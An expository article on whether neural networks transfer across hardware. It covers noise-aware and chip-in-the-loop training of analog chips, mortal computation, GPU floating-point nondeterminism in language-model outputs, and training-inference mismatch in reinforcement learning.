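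Suppose this output is the score for the correct class, and the competing class should score 4, with an independent error of the same size. The correct class's lead of 1 then has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the wrong class scores higher on about 8% of chips. If the lead were 2, this would happen on only about 0.2%. As with the evolved circuits, whether a copy works depends heavily on the margin.

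### Training with the chip in the loop

One remedy is to run every training example on the real chip, so that the training corrects for the chip's defects along with everything else. The difficulty is that backpropagation, the standard training method, needs to know how the output would change if each setting changed, and most chips cannot supply this directly. Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2022), in *Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation*, solved the problem by taking the output from the hardware and the sensitivities from a digital model of it. They call this *physics-aware training*. For each example x, the update is

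y = f_chip(x, θ), measured on the hardware

θ ← θ − r · (∂f_model/∂θ)ᵀ · ∂L/∂y

where θ stands for the settings, L for the loss (a measure of how wrong the output is) and r for the step size. The model can be fairly crude. In principle, the training still makes progress as long as the estimated direction is less than 90 degrees from the true one.

Wright and colleagues trained a network made of laser pulses passing through a crystal to recognize spoken vowels. Their digital model predicted each output to within 1 or 2%, but small errors compounded from layer to layer, so settings trained entirely on the model reached only about 40% accuracy on the real apparatus. When they used the apparatus during training, accuracy was 93%. The test set had only 49 vowels, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

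Retraining an existing network can be quick. In *Pattern representation and recognition with accelerated analog neuromorphic systems* (2017), a network classified 97% of its images correctly in software but only about 72% after transfer to a BrainScaleS wafer. Forty rounds of training in the loop raised its accuracy to 95%. *Inference with Artificial Neural Networks on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2020) reports that such training can replace explicit calibration for some parameters on the later BrainScaleS-2 chip.

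Training can compensate for only a limited amount of mismatch between neurons. In simulations of another kind of on-chip learning, *A feedback control optimizer for online and hardware-aware training* (2026) found that accuracy held up until the mismatch exceeded about 10%. At 20%, accuracy was clearly lower, but replacing each neuron with two restored it.

### What the correction costs on other chips

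Suppose that in the example above, the errors on chip A add up to +0.6. The chip outputs 5.6, so training lowers the sum of the programmed weights to 4.4, which brings the output to 5.0. If the errors on chip B add up to −0.3, the copied network outputs 4.1 on B, while the original weights would have given 4.7. On average over many chips, copying the trained weights doubles the squared error on B from 0.25 to 0.50, because the output then includes both B's own errors and the correction for A's.

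Bashir, Behera and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-chip transfer in quantum photonic neural networks*, derive the general rule for small errors. Let L₀ be the average squared error of settings designed for a perfect chip, and f the fraction of that error that adjusting the settings can remove. After training on one chip, the average squared error is

(1 − f) · L₀ on that chip

(1 + f) · L₀ on other chips.

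Training on one chip lowers a network's performance on other chips by as much as it raises performance on the training chip. A copied network therefore performs worse than one that was not fitted to any chip. Bashir and colleagues tested this rule on simulated chips. With moderate manufacturing errors, the performance gap between the training chip and other chips was 0.97 times the predicted size. With the largest errors they tried, it was 0.72 times the predicted size. A poorer match is expected there because the formula assumes small errors.

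Xu and colleagues found the same pattern. Their network, which read handwritten digits, had a 64-by-64 mesh of simulated interferometers as its last layer. Trained on a computer without data on any chip's defects, it scored 97.4% on an ideal chip and 68.6% on one with manufacturing errors. *Dual-adaptive training*, a refinement of physics-aware training that also learns a better model of the chip, raised the score on the flawed chip to 94.6%. But when they moved those settings to other chips with errors of the same size, the network scored 58.6%, ten percentage points below the one trained without a chip.

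In Xu and colleagues' study, training with real hardware made the network less robust to differences between devices, although Wright and colleagues had suggested it would make networks more robust. When the settings changed slightly, the loss rose nearly three times as steeply after dual-adaptive training as after ordinary training on a computer.

### Training one network for many chips

*Noise-aware training* takes the opposite approach, and makes it impossible to fit any one chip. At each step, the computer invents K chips by drawing their errors ξ from a statistical model, and improves the average result:

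θ ← θ − r · (1/K) · Σ ∇L(θ; ξₖ), with new ξ₁, …, ξ_K at every step.

Roboticists call the same idea domain randomization. Since the errors change at every step, only settings that work on most chips keep helping. This training happens once, for all chips, and needs no measurements of the chip that will run the network.

Rasch and colleagues retrained 11 networks of various kinds in this way and then tested them by programming each one repeatedly onto simulated phase-change hardware. These are the test errors for four of them, in percent:

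| Network and task | In software | Copied without retraining, after 1 hour | Noise-aware, after 1 hour | Noise-aware, after 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, small images | 5.8 | 11.7 | 7.1 | 8.4 |
| ResNet-18, large images | 30.5 | 47.9 | 32.2 | 35.3 |
| DenseNet-121, large images | 25.6 | 47.4 | 28.2 | 36.1 |
| RNN-T, speech | 11.8 | 28.2 | 12.4 | 13.3 |

On a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is the software version, all 11 networks scored above 96% after an hour, and five scored above 99%. The deep image networks did worst, especially after a year of drift.

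Rasch and colleagues also increased each type of error separately, and found that errors in the weights did much less damage than noise at the array's inputs and outputs. This is encouraging for copying, because weight errors are a large part of the difference between copies. Defective devices are more of a problem, since some large image networks lost accuracy noticeably when as few as 0.02% of devices were stuck at a random or maximum value.

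Bashir and colleagues compared the two approaches on 1,000 simulated photonic chips not used in training. In one task, reproducing a given mathematical transformation, noise-aware training lowered the error on new chips by 33 to 37% compared with training on a single chip. Most of that reduction comes from not fitting the settings to any particular chip. When f is close to 1, the rule predicts that the squared error halves, which lowers the error itself by about 29%. In another task, implementing a quantum logic gate called CNOT, the average error fell from 0.191 to 0.027 at moderate variability, because the training also found settings that manufacturing errors affect much less.

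They also trained the chips to tell genuine banknotes from forged ones. With small manufacturing errors, every method scored above 99.5% on new chips, so single-chip training did no visible harm. The methods differed only when the errors were large, again because of the margin. At three times the moderate level, the typical shift between chips exceeded the margin for 18% of banknotes after single-chip training, but for less than 2% after noise-aware training. At that level the noise-aware network still classified 98.1% of banknotes correctly, although the light inside the chips followed the intended transformation rather poorly.

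### When the model of the errors is wrong

Noise-aware training depends on how well its statistical model matches real chips. Bashir and colleagues tested it on simulated chips drawn from the same distribution as those used in training, which is the most favourable case. When they trained with an incorrect model of how errors on a chip are correlated, the benefit shrank. In *Extending Straight-Through Estimation for Robust Neural Networks on Analog CIM Hardware*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out that most noise models are idealized because backpropagation needs smooth functions. They used a more realistic model to compute the output and ignored the noise when computing the gradient, which raised accuracy on images by up to 5.3%. This resembles physics-aware training, but with a detailed simulation in place of the chip.

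Xu and colleagues' own method avoids the need for an error model. *Sharpness-aware training* first moves the settings a short distance in the direction that makes the loss rise fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original settings:

θ ← θ − r · ∇L(θ + Δ), where Δ = α · ∇L(θ) / ‖∇L(θ)‖.

The training therefore favours regions where small changes of any kind do little harm. It can also run with a chip in the loop, and it then gives a network that performs well on that chip and on others. The table compares results from both sets of simulations:

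| Task | Training | Accuracy on training chip | Accuracy on other chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Xu and colleagues | dual-adaptive, one chip in the loop | 94.6% | 58.6% |
| Digits, Xu and colleagues | sharpness-aware, one chip in the loop | 97.1% | 95.2% |
| Banknotes, Bashir and colleagues, largest errors | one chip | at least 99.9% | 67.9% |
| Banknotes, Bashir and colleagues, largest errors | noise-aware, no particular chip | – | 93.7% |

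Xu and colleagues report that noise-aware training reached only 79.8% accuracy on the digits, but their comparison put it at a disadvantage. The noise they injected into the phases had a standard deviation of 0.01 radians, at least fifteen times smaller than the manufacturing errors in the test. Bashir and colleagues, who matched the noise to the errors, found noise-aware training better than sharpness-aware training on all their quantum tasks. Noise-aware training is therefore probably the better choice for a designer with good statistics on a factory's chips, while sharpness-aware training looks safer for a designer without them.

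A shared network also takes less time to train. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, dual-adaptive training took 1,273 seconds, while sharpness-aware training without a chip in the loop took 514 seconds and scored 92.3%. Someone with 1,000 chips would have to repeat dual-adaptive training for each chip, which would take about 15 days of computing in all, but would need to run sharpness-aware training only once.

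*LCAP* (2026) describes a compromise that uses data from 80 earlier photonic chips to learn how chips of that design tend to differ, then adapts the settings to a new chip with only a few measurements. The chips are simulated, and the simulation assumes the pattern of their differences. *Transferable Learning on Analog Hardware* (2022) proposes copying the transformation that a chip performs instead of its settings. A photonic chip with worse defects can produce fewer transformations, so better chips should be able to reproduce exactly what a network learned on a very faulty one.

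### Real chips and larger models

Nearly all of these transfer figures come from simulated chips. *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (2025) reports a test on five randomly chosen specimens of a chip that computes with capacitors. Each specimen ran the same 4,078 test images ten times. Results varied by less than 0.14% between runs on the same chip, and also differed slightly between chips. This shows that an analog network can work on several specimens, but five are too few to show how often a bad one occurs.

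*Bulk-Switching Memristor-based Compute-In-Memory Module for Deep Neural Network Training* (2023) reports that networks trained on one memristor chip lost almost no accuracy when transferred to another without retraining. The worst of three lost under 2%, whereas networks trained in software lost a great deal. This seems to contradict the rule that fitting a network to one chip makes it worse on others, probably because writing to a memristor is random. Every update during training leaves new errors in the weights, so each step is something like training on a new chip, as in noise-aware training. If so, networks become hard to copy when they are trained on errors that stay fixed, and using a chip in training is harmless in itself.

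Work on language models is at an earlier stage. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) cites a large noise-aware retraining effort by Büchel and colleagues (2025) and reports that the language models studied for analog hardware so far have 1 to 3 billion parameters. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) studied models with up to 8 billion. They left the original weights fixed on the analog arrays and trained only a small set of additional weights to compensate for hardware errors. With this method, many chips could share one model, each with its own small correction, which would take much less computation than retraining all the weights.

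Designers can also move the most sensitive calculations to digital hardware, which requires no knowledge of the individual chip. In *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference* (2026), analog noise raised the average perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of nine language models from 11.06 to 33.91. Handling the first few and the most recent words of the text digitally lowered it to 11.95.

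### Mortal computation

With mortal computation, Geoffrey Hinton proposes accepting that a network cannot be copied. In the abstract of his talk *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) argues that computers that learn what to do no longer need software that is separable from hardware. They could use very low-power analog circuits and exploit the peculiarities of each one, as brains do, but the knowledge would then be lost when the hardware fails.

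Mortal computation is meant to save energy. In a 2022 interview with Radical Ventures, an investment firm in which he is an investor, Hinton said that it "may be the only option" for running a trillion-parameter network on a few watts. This was a conjecture unsupported by measurements. He also described a drawback: every machine has to be trained separately, "like having a billion toddlers".

Hinton's answer to the loss of knowledge is *distillation*, in which a new chip B learns to imitate the outputs of the old chip A:

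θ_B ← θ_B − r · ∇D(output of A for x, output of B for x),

where D measures the difference between the two outputs. No weights pass from one chip to the other. Chip B therefore does not inherit the corrections for A's defects, which do the damage in direct copying, and it learns to work around its own. But the copy is only approximate, it is least reliable on inputs unlike the training examples, and each new chip has to go through the process. Hinton calls it "slow and painful". Digital copies of a network, by contrast, can each study different data and pool what they have learned by averaging their weight changes. Partly for this reason, Hinton concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better at acquiring knowledge.

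The experiments on noise-aware training weaken the argument that low energy use requires mortal computation. Analog arrays save energy by computing where the weights are stored, and they save just as much with weights that work on every chip. Hinton's argument is stronger for hardware much less uniform than today's, which might be cheaper to make. In the banknote task with the largest errors, a network trained on its own chip scored at least 99.9%, while the best shared network averaged 93.7%. With small errors there was practically no difference. The appeal of mortal computation therefore depends on how much variation between chips a manufacturer would accept to reduce cost or power. Nobody has yet shown that a less uniform chip would save enough energy to be worth it.

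*Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* distinguishes two senses of "mortal computation". In the weaker sense, it is an ordinary computation that an outside programmer does not fully know. In the stronger sense, it goes beyond what a standard digital computer can do. The simulated chips fit the weaker sense, since their networks ran on digital computers and were hard to copy only because the training did not use the other chips' errors. In the example with 100 weights, someone who had measured every error on both chips could get an exact copy by adding chip A's errors to the programmed weights and subtracting chip B's. For a real chip with billions of devices that drift, measuring the errors could easily take more work than retraining.

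## Do two GPUs give the same answer from the same model?

The weights of a digital network are numbers in a file, so every copy is exact, but two GPUs with identical copies can still produce different text from the same prompt. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave three language models the same problems on three types of Nvidia GPU. Depending on the model and the test, at least two of the GPU types produced different text on 31% to 100% of the problems. Healthy GPUs of one type normally produce exactly the same results when they run the same software on the same batch of inputs, so the output depends on the configuration rather than the individual chip.

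### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractional numbers in a *floating-point* format, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, so they have to round after almost every operation. Language models usually run in *bfloat16*, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers. The number 257 lies halfway between two of them, and the standard rule rounds it to the one whose last binary digit is 0, which is 256. The result of a sum therefore depends on the grouping:

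(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258.

Unlike addition in exact arithmetic, floating-point addition isn't associative, so the result can depend on how the numbers are grouped. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines in 2025, gives an example with eight numbers whose true sum is zero. Adding them in shuffled orders produced 102 different results.

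The bfloat16 example exaggerates the problem, because real matrix programs usually multiply bfloat16 numbers but add up the products in a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits. In that format, adding 1 stops having an effect only when the total reaches 16,777,216. But *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (Fuadi, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model running in bfloat16 still rounds the result of each operation back to bfloat16 before the next one. Suppose one GPU's 32-bit total is 256.9999 and another's is 257.0001. They round to 256 and 258, so a difference of less than one part in a million becomes nearly 1%. Most tiny differences disappear at this step because both totals round to the same number, but a model does so many sums that some pairs of totals will round to different numbers.

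Möller and colleagues filled a 100-by-100 matrix with the value 0.01 and used a matrix multiplication to add up the squares of all its entries, which should give 1. They got 0.99999994 on an A100 and 0.99999905 on an H100. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so the A100's answer is one step below 1 and the H100's is sixteen steps below.

### What sets the order

A GPU runs each operation as a small program called a *kernel*. In a matrix multiplication, every output is a sum of products, often thousands of them. The kernel splits this sum into blocks, adds up each block and combines the subtotals. Software libraries contain many kernels for the same operation, with different block sizes, and select one based on the GPU type and the shape of the matrices. When Cooper and colleagues ran the same automatic search for the fastest kernel settings on an A100, an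 L40S and an H100, the search found the same settings on all three GPUs for only three of nine matrix shapes.

Modern GPUs also have special units that multiply and add whole blocks of numbers in one instruction. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), which describes a method for imitating Nvidia's units on ordinary processors, the way these units add numbers is specific to each implementation and only partly visible to programmers.

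Fuadi and colleagues ran one matrix multiplication on an Nvidia A100 and an AMD MI210 to separate the effect of the kernel's order of addition from that of the order inside the matrix instructions. With each vendor's own kernels, 14,738 of the 15,552 outputs differed. With a kernel that added the blocks in the same order on both GPUs, 15,211 still differed. But when both GPUs added the products one at a time, without the matrix instructions, all the outputs matched. So on these two GPUs, the order inside the matrix instructions is enough to make most outputs differ, even when the kernel adds the blocks in the same order.

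Batch size can change the result because it affects how a GPU divides sums among its cores. When a server processes many requests together, each core can compute whole sums by itself. With few requests, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and add their subtotals at the end. In the example above, one core adding from left to right would get 256, while two cores, one holding the 256 and the other adding the two 1s, would get 258. Thinking Machines computed one row of a matrix product alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows. The results differed by as much as 1,669, in sums whose individual terms are as large as a million.

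The batch size in an online service depends on how many other people are sending requests. Users can't see this, so the differences in output look random to them. According to Thinking Machines, the kernels that language models use to generate text give the same result whatever order the cores finish in, so the common explanation that the differences come from this unpredictable order is wrong. The same multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same data, gave the same bits every time.

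Large models often run on several GPUs, each adding up part of a sum, so two GPUs group the terms differently from four. In tests reported in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the probabilities that a model assigned to its chosen words tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two. But the output need not change if each sum stays on one GPU. *EigenAI* reports identical outputs with different numbers of GPUs, perhaps because its software gives each GPU complete layers.

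### Is it ever the individual chip?

Nvidia's guarantee covers much the same conditions. A thread on its developer forum, *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, quotes the documentation of cuBLAS, the company's library for matrix arithmetic. One version of the library gives the same bits at every run on GPUs with the same architecture and the same number of processing blocks, but a new version may give different bits. Nvidia also warns that results may differ between architectures. The guarantees for other software are similarly narrow. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), PyTorch's deterministic mode covers one release on one platform, and Intel's mathematics library repeats its results only while the program, the type of instructions and the number of threads stay the same. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes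 a fully auditable training run, warns that a run can repeat exactly on one GPU and still give different results on another GPU model.

None of these conditions involves the individual chip, which is consistent with the tests in which Cankaya and *EigenAI* found bit-identical results on separate GPUs of the same type. The *EigenAI* test covered 10,000 runs on two H100 machines and compared the model's internal scores as well as its text. Even between the A100 and the H100, which never matched, the scores differed by only about one part in ten million. These tests covered too few chips to show how rare a deviating chip is.

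Nvidia lets operators divide one GPU into several smaller virtual ones, and Möller and colleagues compared a partition of an A100 with an ordinary A100. The two gave bit-identical results on ResNet-18, an image classifier. Their results differed on two other image classifiers, by enough that the team could build models that gave the same picture different labels on the two devices. Two devices of the same hardware type can therefore give different results. A partition normally has fewer processing blocks, so the cuBLAS guarantee doesn't cover it. On ResNet-18, the library probably selected kernels that did their sums in the same order anyway.

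Different types of GPU can also give the same answer. Cooper and colleagues ran seven matrix multiplications in 32-bit arithmetic on an A100, an L40S and an H100, using Nvidia's library. The A100 and L40S disagreed on all seven, but the H100 matched the A100 on three and the L40S on two. Cooper and colleagues attribute these matches to the library happening to select the same kernel. All three GPUs matched on all seven when the kernels added numbers in a fixed order and did not use the special matrix units.

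Two healthy GPUs of the same type could still give different answers if the program chooses its kernels by timing several candidates on each machine and keeping the fastest, as some programs do. When Cooper and colleagues repeated such a search on a single GPU, it picked different settings for one of the nine matrix shapes, because candidates with nearly equal speeds changed order between timings. GPUs of the same type differ in speed by several percent, so process variation could lead the same search to select different kernels on two GPUs, and their answers would then differ. None of these experiments tested for this, but fixing the choice of kernels in advance prevents it.

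### From a last digit to a different text

A language model generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary, and *greedy decoding* always picks the one with the highest score, so there is no deliberate randomness. Let g be the top token's lead over the second-highest on one GPU, and Δ the amount by which this lead changes on another. The second GPU produces a different token if the lead shrinks and Δ is larger than g.

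Yuan and colleagues show such a case. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The difference between two words' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the gap shrank from 0.125 to practically zero. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the scores were in that range, a single rounding step in one of them could have changed the word.

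After the switch, the two runs are continuing different texts, and nothing makes them converge again. Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. It produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City", both of which are true. The differences were caused by batch size, since all 1,000 answers were identical once the company had installed kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size.

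How often texts diverge depends on how common near-ties are. Cooper and colleagues measured the lead at 2.6 million tokens and found that about 1% were within 0.1 of a tie. Below that, the share of tokens within a distance x of a tie is roughly ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17 depending on the model. Since only half of all shifts go against the leader, the chance that any one token changes is about

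p ≈ ½ · ρ · |Δ|,

and the chance that a text of n tokens differs somewhere is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The typical shift between GPU types was 0.063 in bfloat16 and about 0.00002 in 32-bit arithmetic. With ρ = 0.1, this gives:

| Length of text | Chance of a difference, bfloat16 | Chance of a difference, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 27% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 tokens | practically 100% | 1% |

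These figures are rough because they use one typical shift, while the real shifts vary. When Cooper and colleagues used the full range of leads and shifts, their predictions were typically about 1.5 times the rates they measured. The formula also shows that higher precision helps by making the shifts smaller. Shifts that are ten times smaller make changed tokens ten times rarer, but never eliminate them. Even with 32-bit arithmetic, up to 0.5% of problems gave different texts.

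Longer answers are also less likely to match between GPUs from different vendors. In the comparison by Fuadi and colleagues, only 9% of the scores from Jais, an 8-billion-parameter model, were exactly the same on the AMD and Nvidia GPUs, but 93.5% of its answers, which averaged 12.5 tokens, were identical. For OLMoE, which wrote 1,024 tokens every time, only 34% of the answers were identical.

No type of accelerator seems much noisier than the others. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models on three Nvidia GPUs and a Huawei Ascend 910, and repeated each question 50 times alongside different sets of other questions. Token probabilities varied by almost the same amount on all four devices. In a separate test, they varied by similar amounts in models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. The variation was large only for tokens with middling probabilities.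 If a token has probability p and its score shifts by a small δ, its probability changes by about p(1 − p)δ. A score shift of 0.1 therefore moves a 50% token by about 2.5 percentage points, but a 99% token by only about 0.1 points. The variation in a model's text therefore probably depends mainly on how often its top tokens have similar probabilities and how much it writes, so models that reason at length before answering should be affected most.

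The evidence on batch size is conflicting. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones. The two experiments varied different things, but together they give no reason to consider any particular batch size safe.

Outputs in these comparisons can also differ for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. The standard prompt format for one of the Llama models includes the current date. When Cooper and colleagues ran a series of tests past midnight, the date in the prompts changed, and up to 37.6% of prompts produced different texts on different GPUs in a comparison that would otherwise have shown no differences. They kept the date constant for the measurements they report.

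### Different answers, similar scores

None of this means that a model is better on one GPU than on another. A changed word may not affect the conclusion, and when it does, it may correct a wrong answer as easily as introduce an error.

The best-known figures on accuracy come from Yuan and colleagues. They tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models, on competition mathematics and programming problems. They ran each model with greedy decoding in 12 settings, covering every combination of GPU type (L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 settings, in percentage points, for two of the tests, AIME 2024 (30 problems) and MATH500 (500 problems).

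| Model | AIME 2024, bfloat16 | AIME 2024, 32-bit | MATH500, bfloat16 | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The first two are the reasoning models. For the first, over 90% of the MATH500 answers in bfloat16 differed somewhere between settings, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. The length of its AIME answers had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens.

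The 9.15 attracts the most attention, but it comes from a test on which each problem is worth 3.3 points. Suppose that the settings have no effect on the model's ability, and that each one simply gives it a fresh attempt at every problem. If it solves a problem with probability q, its accuracy on N problems has a standard deviation of

√(average of q(1 − q) / N).

Fresh attempts at the same 30 problems can produce a standard deviation of at most 9.1 points, which happens when the model has a 50% chance of solving each problem. One model's observed 9.15 is suspiciously high, right at that limit, but a standard deviation estimated from 12 settings is uncertain by about a fifth. The other three models are far below the limit. With 500 problems the limit is 2.2 points, and all four models are below it. Fresh attempts could therefore account for nearly all of the spread, even if no setting is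 better than another.

This is still a serious problem for anyone who relies on a single run. Because of the optimizer's curse, a researcher who tried all 12 settings and reported the best would overstate the first model's AIME score by about 1.6 standard deviations on average, or 15 points. The extra points would disappear in the next setting.

Averaging over many runs shrinks differences caused by chance, but a real advantage for some settings would remain. Yuan and colleagues also tested the models in six combinations of batch size and number of GPUs using random sampling, where the software draws each token according to its probability. With 16 runs per problem in bfloat16, average AIME accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.7 points across the six combinations. With 64 runs, the standard deviation was 0.2 to 0.9 points, and for the model with the 9.15 figure it fell from 1.7 to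 0.4.

The sampling test didn't compare GPU types, so the evidence about them is less direct. Even if the whole spread in the MATH500 results came from the difference between the L40S and the A100, average accuracy on the two GPUs could differ by only about 3 points for the most variable model and 2 or less for the others. Fuadi and colleagues also changed the number format on the AMD GPU, which altered the rounding throughout the computation. On MMLU, a test with about 14,000 questions, the accuracy of each of their four models changed by less than 0.2 points.

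There is strong evidence that individual answers change between GPU types, but little evidence that average accuracy does. Measured by average accuracy, the instance gap for an ordinary model is close to zero. An auditor who needs to reproduce one particular answer will often fail on a different GPU type.

Changing the software can have a larger effect. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compares six programs for running language models, all with Llama 3.1 8B on an L40 GPU. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, five of the programs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, about as much variation as repeated runs would produce. The sixth, Ollama, scored 73.3%. Rounding order can't plausibly explain a ten-point drop on a test of over a thousand problems. A different default setting, such as more heavily compressed weights, is a more likely cause, in which case Ollama would score lower on any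 GPU.

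## Can a trained model or a program come to depend on a particular GPU?

Moving a finished language model to another GPU type hardly changes its average accuracy, but reinforcement learning can fail if the program that trains the model and the program that runs it round numbers differently. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), a model's score on a mathematics test fell from 0.293 to 0.067 during training when the two programs disagreed slightly, but reached 0.534 when they agreed exactly. Dependence on particular hardware can also come from a faulty chip, a search for the fastest program, or a deliberate attack.

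### Two engines with the same weights

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes several answers to each problem and a program scores them. Training then makes the tokens in the better answers more likely and those in the worse answers less likely. Writing the answers takes a lot of compute, so most systems use an *inference engine* built for speed, such as vLLM. A separate *training engine*, such as FSDP or Megatron, computes the changes to the weights. Both engines load the same weights, but their kernels add numbers in different orders, which leads to different rounding errors.

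Suppose that the inference engine chose a token to which it gave probability q, and that the training engine gives the same token probability p. The *training-inference mismatch* for that token is

δ = log p − log q,

which is 0 if the engines agree. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* reports that δ is small on average but comes close to 1 in size for a few extreme tokens, which means that one engine's probability is about 2.7 times the other's. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), who described the problem early on, even found tokens with a probability of 1 in one engine and 0 in the other.

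How much a disagreement matters depends on how confident the model is. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measure the disagreement by ε, the difference between the two engines' log-odds for the token, and show that

p / q = p + (1 − p) · e^ε.

If ε is 0.5, the ratio is 1.006 for a token with p = 0.99 and 1.58 for a token with p = 0.1. The measured spread of ε was nearly the same for likely and unlikely tokens, so the ratios are wrong mainly for unlikely ones.

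The largest disagreements occur in *mixture-of-experts* models, in which a router scores many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only the few with the highest scores. If two experts are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one is picked, and different weights then process the token. Yu and colleagues found that the disagreements in a model without experts stayed close to zero, as rounding would predict. In a mixture-of-experts model, most were just as small but a few were very large, and the large ones became more common as the engines picked different experts in more layers.

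### How the mismatch biases training

Let π(y) be the probability of a whole answer y according to the training engine, μ(y) its probability according to the inference engine, and R(y) its score. The training should follow the average of

R(y) · ∇ log π(y)

over answers drawn with probability π(y), but the inference engine draws them with probability μ(y). If an answer has a probability of 1% under π and 2% under μ, it turns up twice as often as it should and has twice the influence on the weights. Multiplying its contribution by π(y)/μ(y), here one half, corrects this. The factor is called an *importance weight*.

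The weight for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens had a ratio of 1.002, the product would be about 7.4. Real ratios partly cancel, but *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the mismatch grew with the length of the answer.

Many training methods use each batch of answers for several updates, so they already weight each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and limit how much a large ratio can count. When the inference engine has written the answer, the correct ratio is

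p_new / q_old = (p_new / p_old) × (p_old / q_old).

The factor p_new / p_old measures how far training has moved the model, and p_old / q_old measures the mismatch. Some systems compute both the new and old probabilities on the training engine, so their ratio omits the mismatch. If q_old is 0.10 and p_old is 0.12, the ratio before any update should be 1.2, but these systems use 1.

### Training runs that collapsed

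*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* tests whether the mismatch alone can ruin a training run. It introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. The table compares the training rewards (the average scores of the answers written during training) of runs that used VeXact and runs that used vLLM.

| Model and method | With vLLM | With VeXact |
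|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, each batch used once | falls from 0.574 to 0.255 | 0.753, still improving |
| Qwen3-1.7B, old probability from the training engine | falls from 0.87 to almost 0 | about 0.93 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, old probability from the inference engine | falls to about 0.4 | about 0.93 |

Only the first model is a mixture of experts. The runs differed only in the inference engine, and the smaller model's results held up with three random seeds, so this is good evidence that the mismatch caused the collapse. The dependence is on software, since the hardware did not change. The larger model's runs all used 64 H100 GPUs.

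The method in the last row fails even though it uses the correct ratio. The training engine computes the direction of each update, so part of the update improves the probabilities only as that engine computes them, rounding included. In a small test, the probabilities of 17.3% of the tokens moved in the wrong direction, whereas none did with VeXact. This shows that some of the training failed to carry over from one engine to the other. Showing that the model had adapted to the training engine would also require generating answers with that engine and finding that they scored better.

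Physics-aware training of analog chips also takes its outputs from one system and its gradients from another, yet it works even when the two match only roughly. Reinforcement learning probably tolerates less mismatch because the mismatch can grow during training. Qi and colleagues found that it kept growing in runs that later collapsed but stayed bounded in stable runs.

Thinking Machines saw the same pattern in its own runs training a Qwen model to solve mathematics problems. Without importance weights, the reward collapsed partway through, at about the time the mismatch spiked. Training went smoothly with importance weights, and also when the company made the two engines match bit for bit.

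### Correcting the mismatch or removing it

Importance weights don't always work so well. Qi and colleagues collected 1,460 mathematics problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved in 20% to 80% of its attempts, so good training should bring its success rate close to 100%. All the methods in the table below took their answers from the same kind of model on A100 GPUs. Where a row has two figures, they come from two training frameworks.

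| Method | Number format | Best accuracy | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, a standard method, without correction | bfloat16 | 73% and 84% | collapsed |
| GRPO with a capped weight for each token | bfloat16 | 82% and 88% | collapsed |
| GRPO with whole-answer weights, extreme answers dropped | bfloat16 | 95% | stable but slow |
| Plain importance weights | FP16 | 99% | stable |

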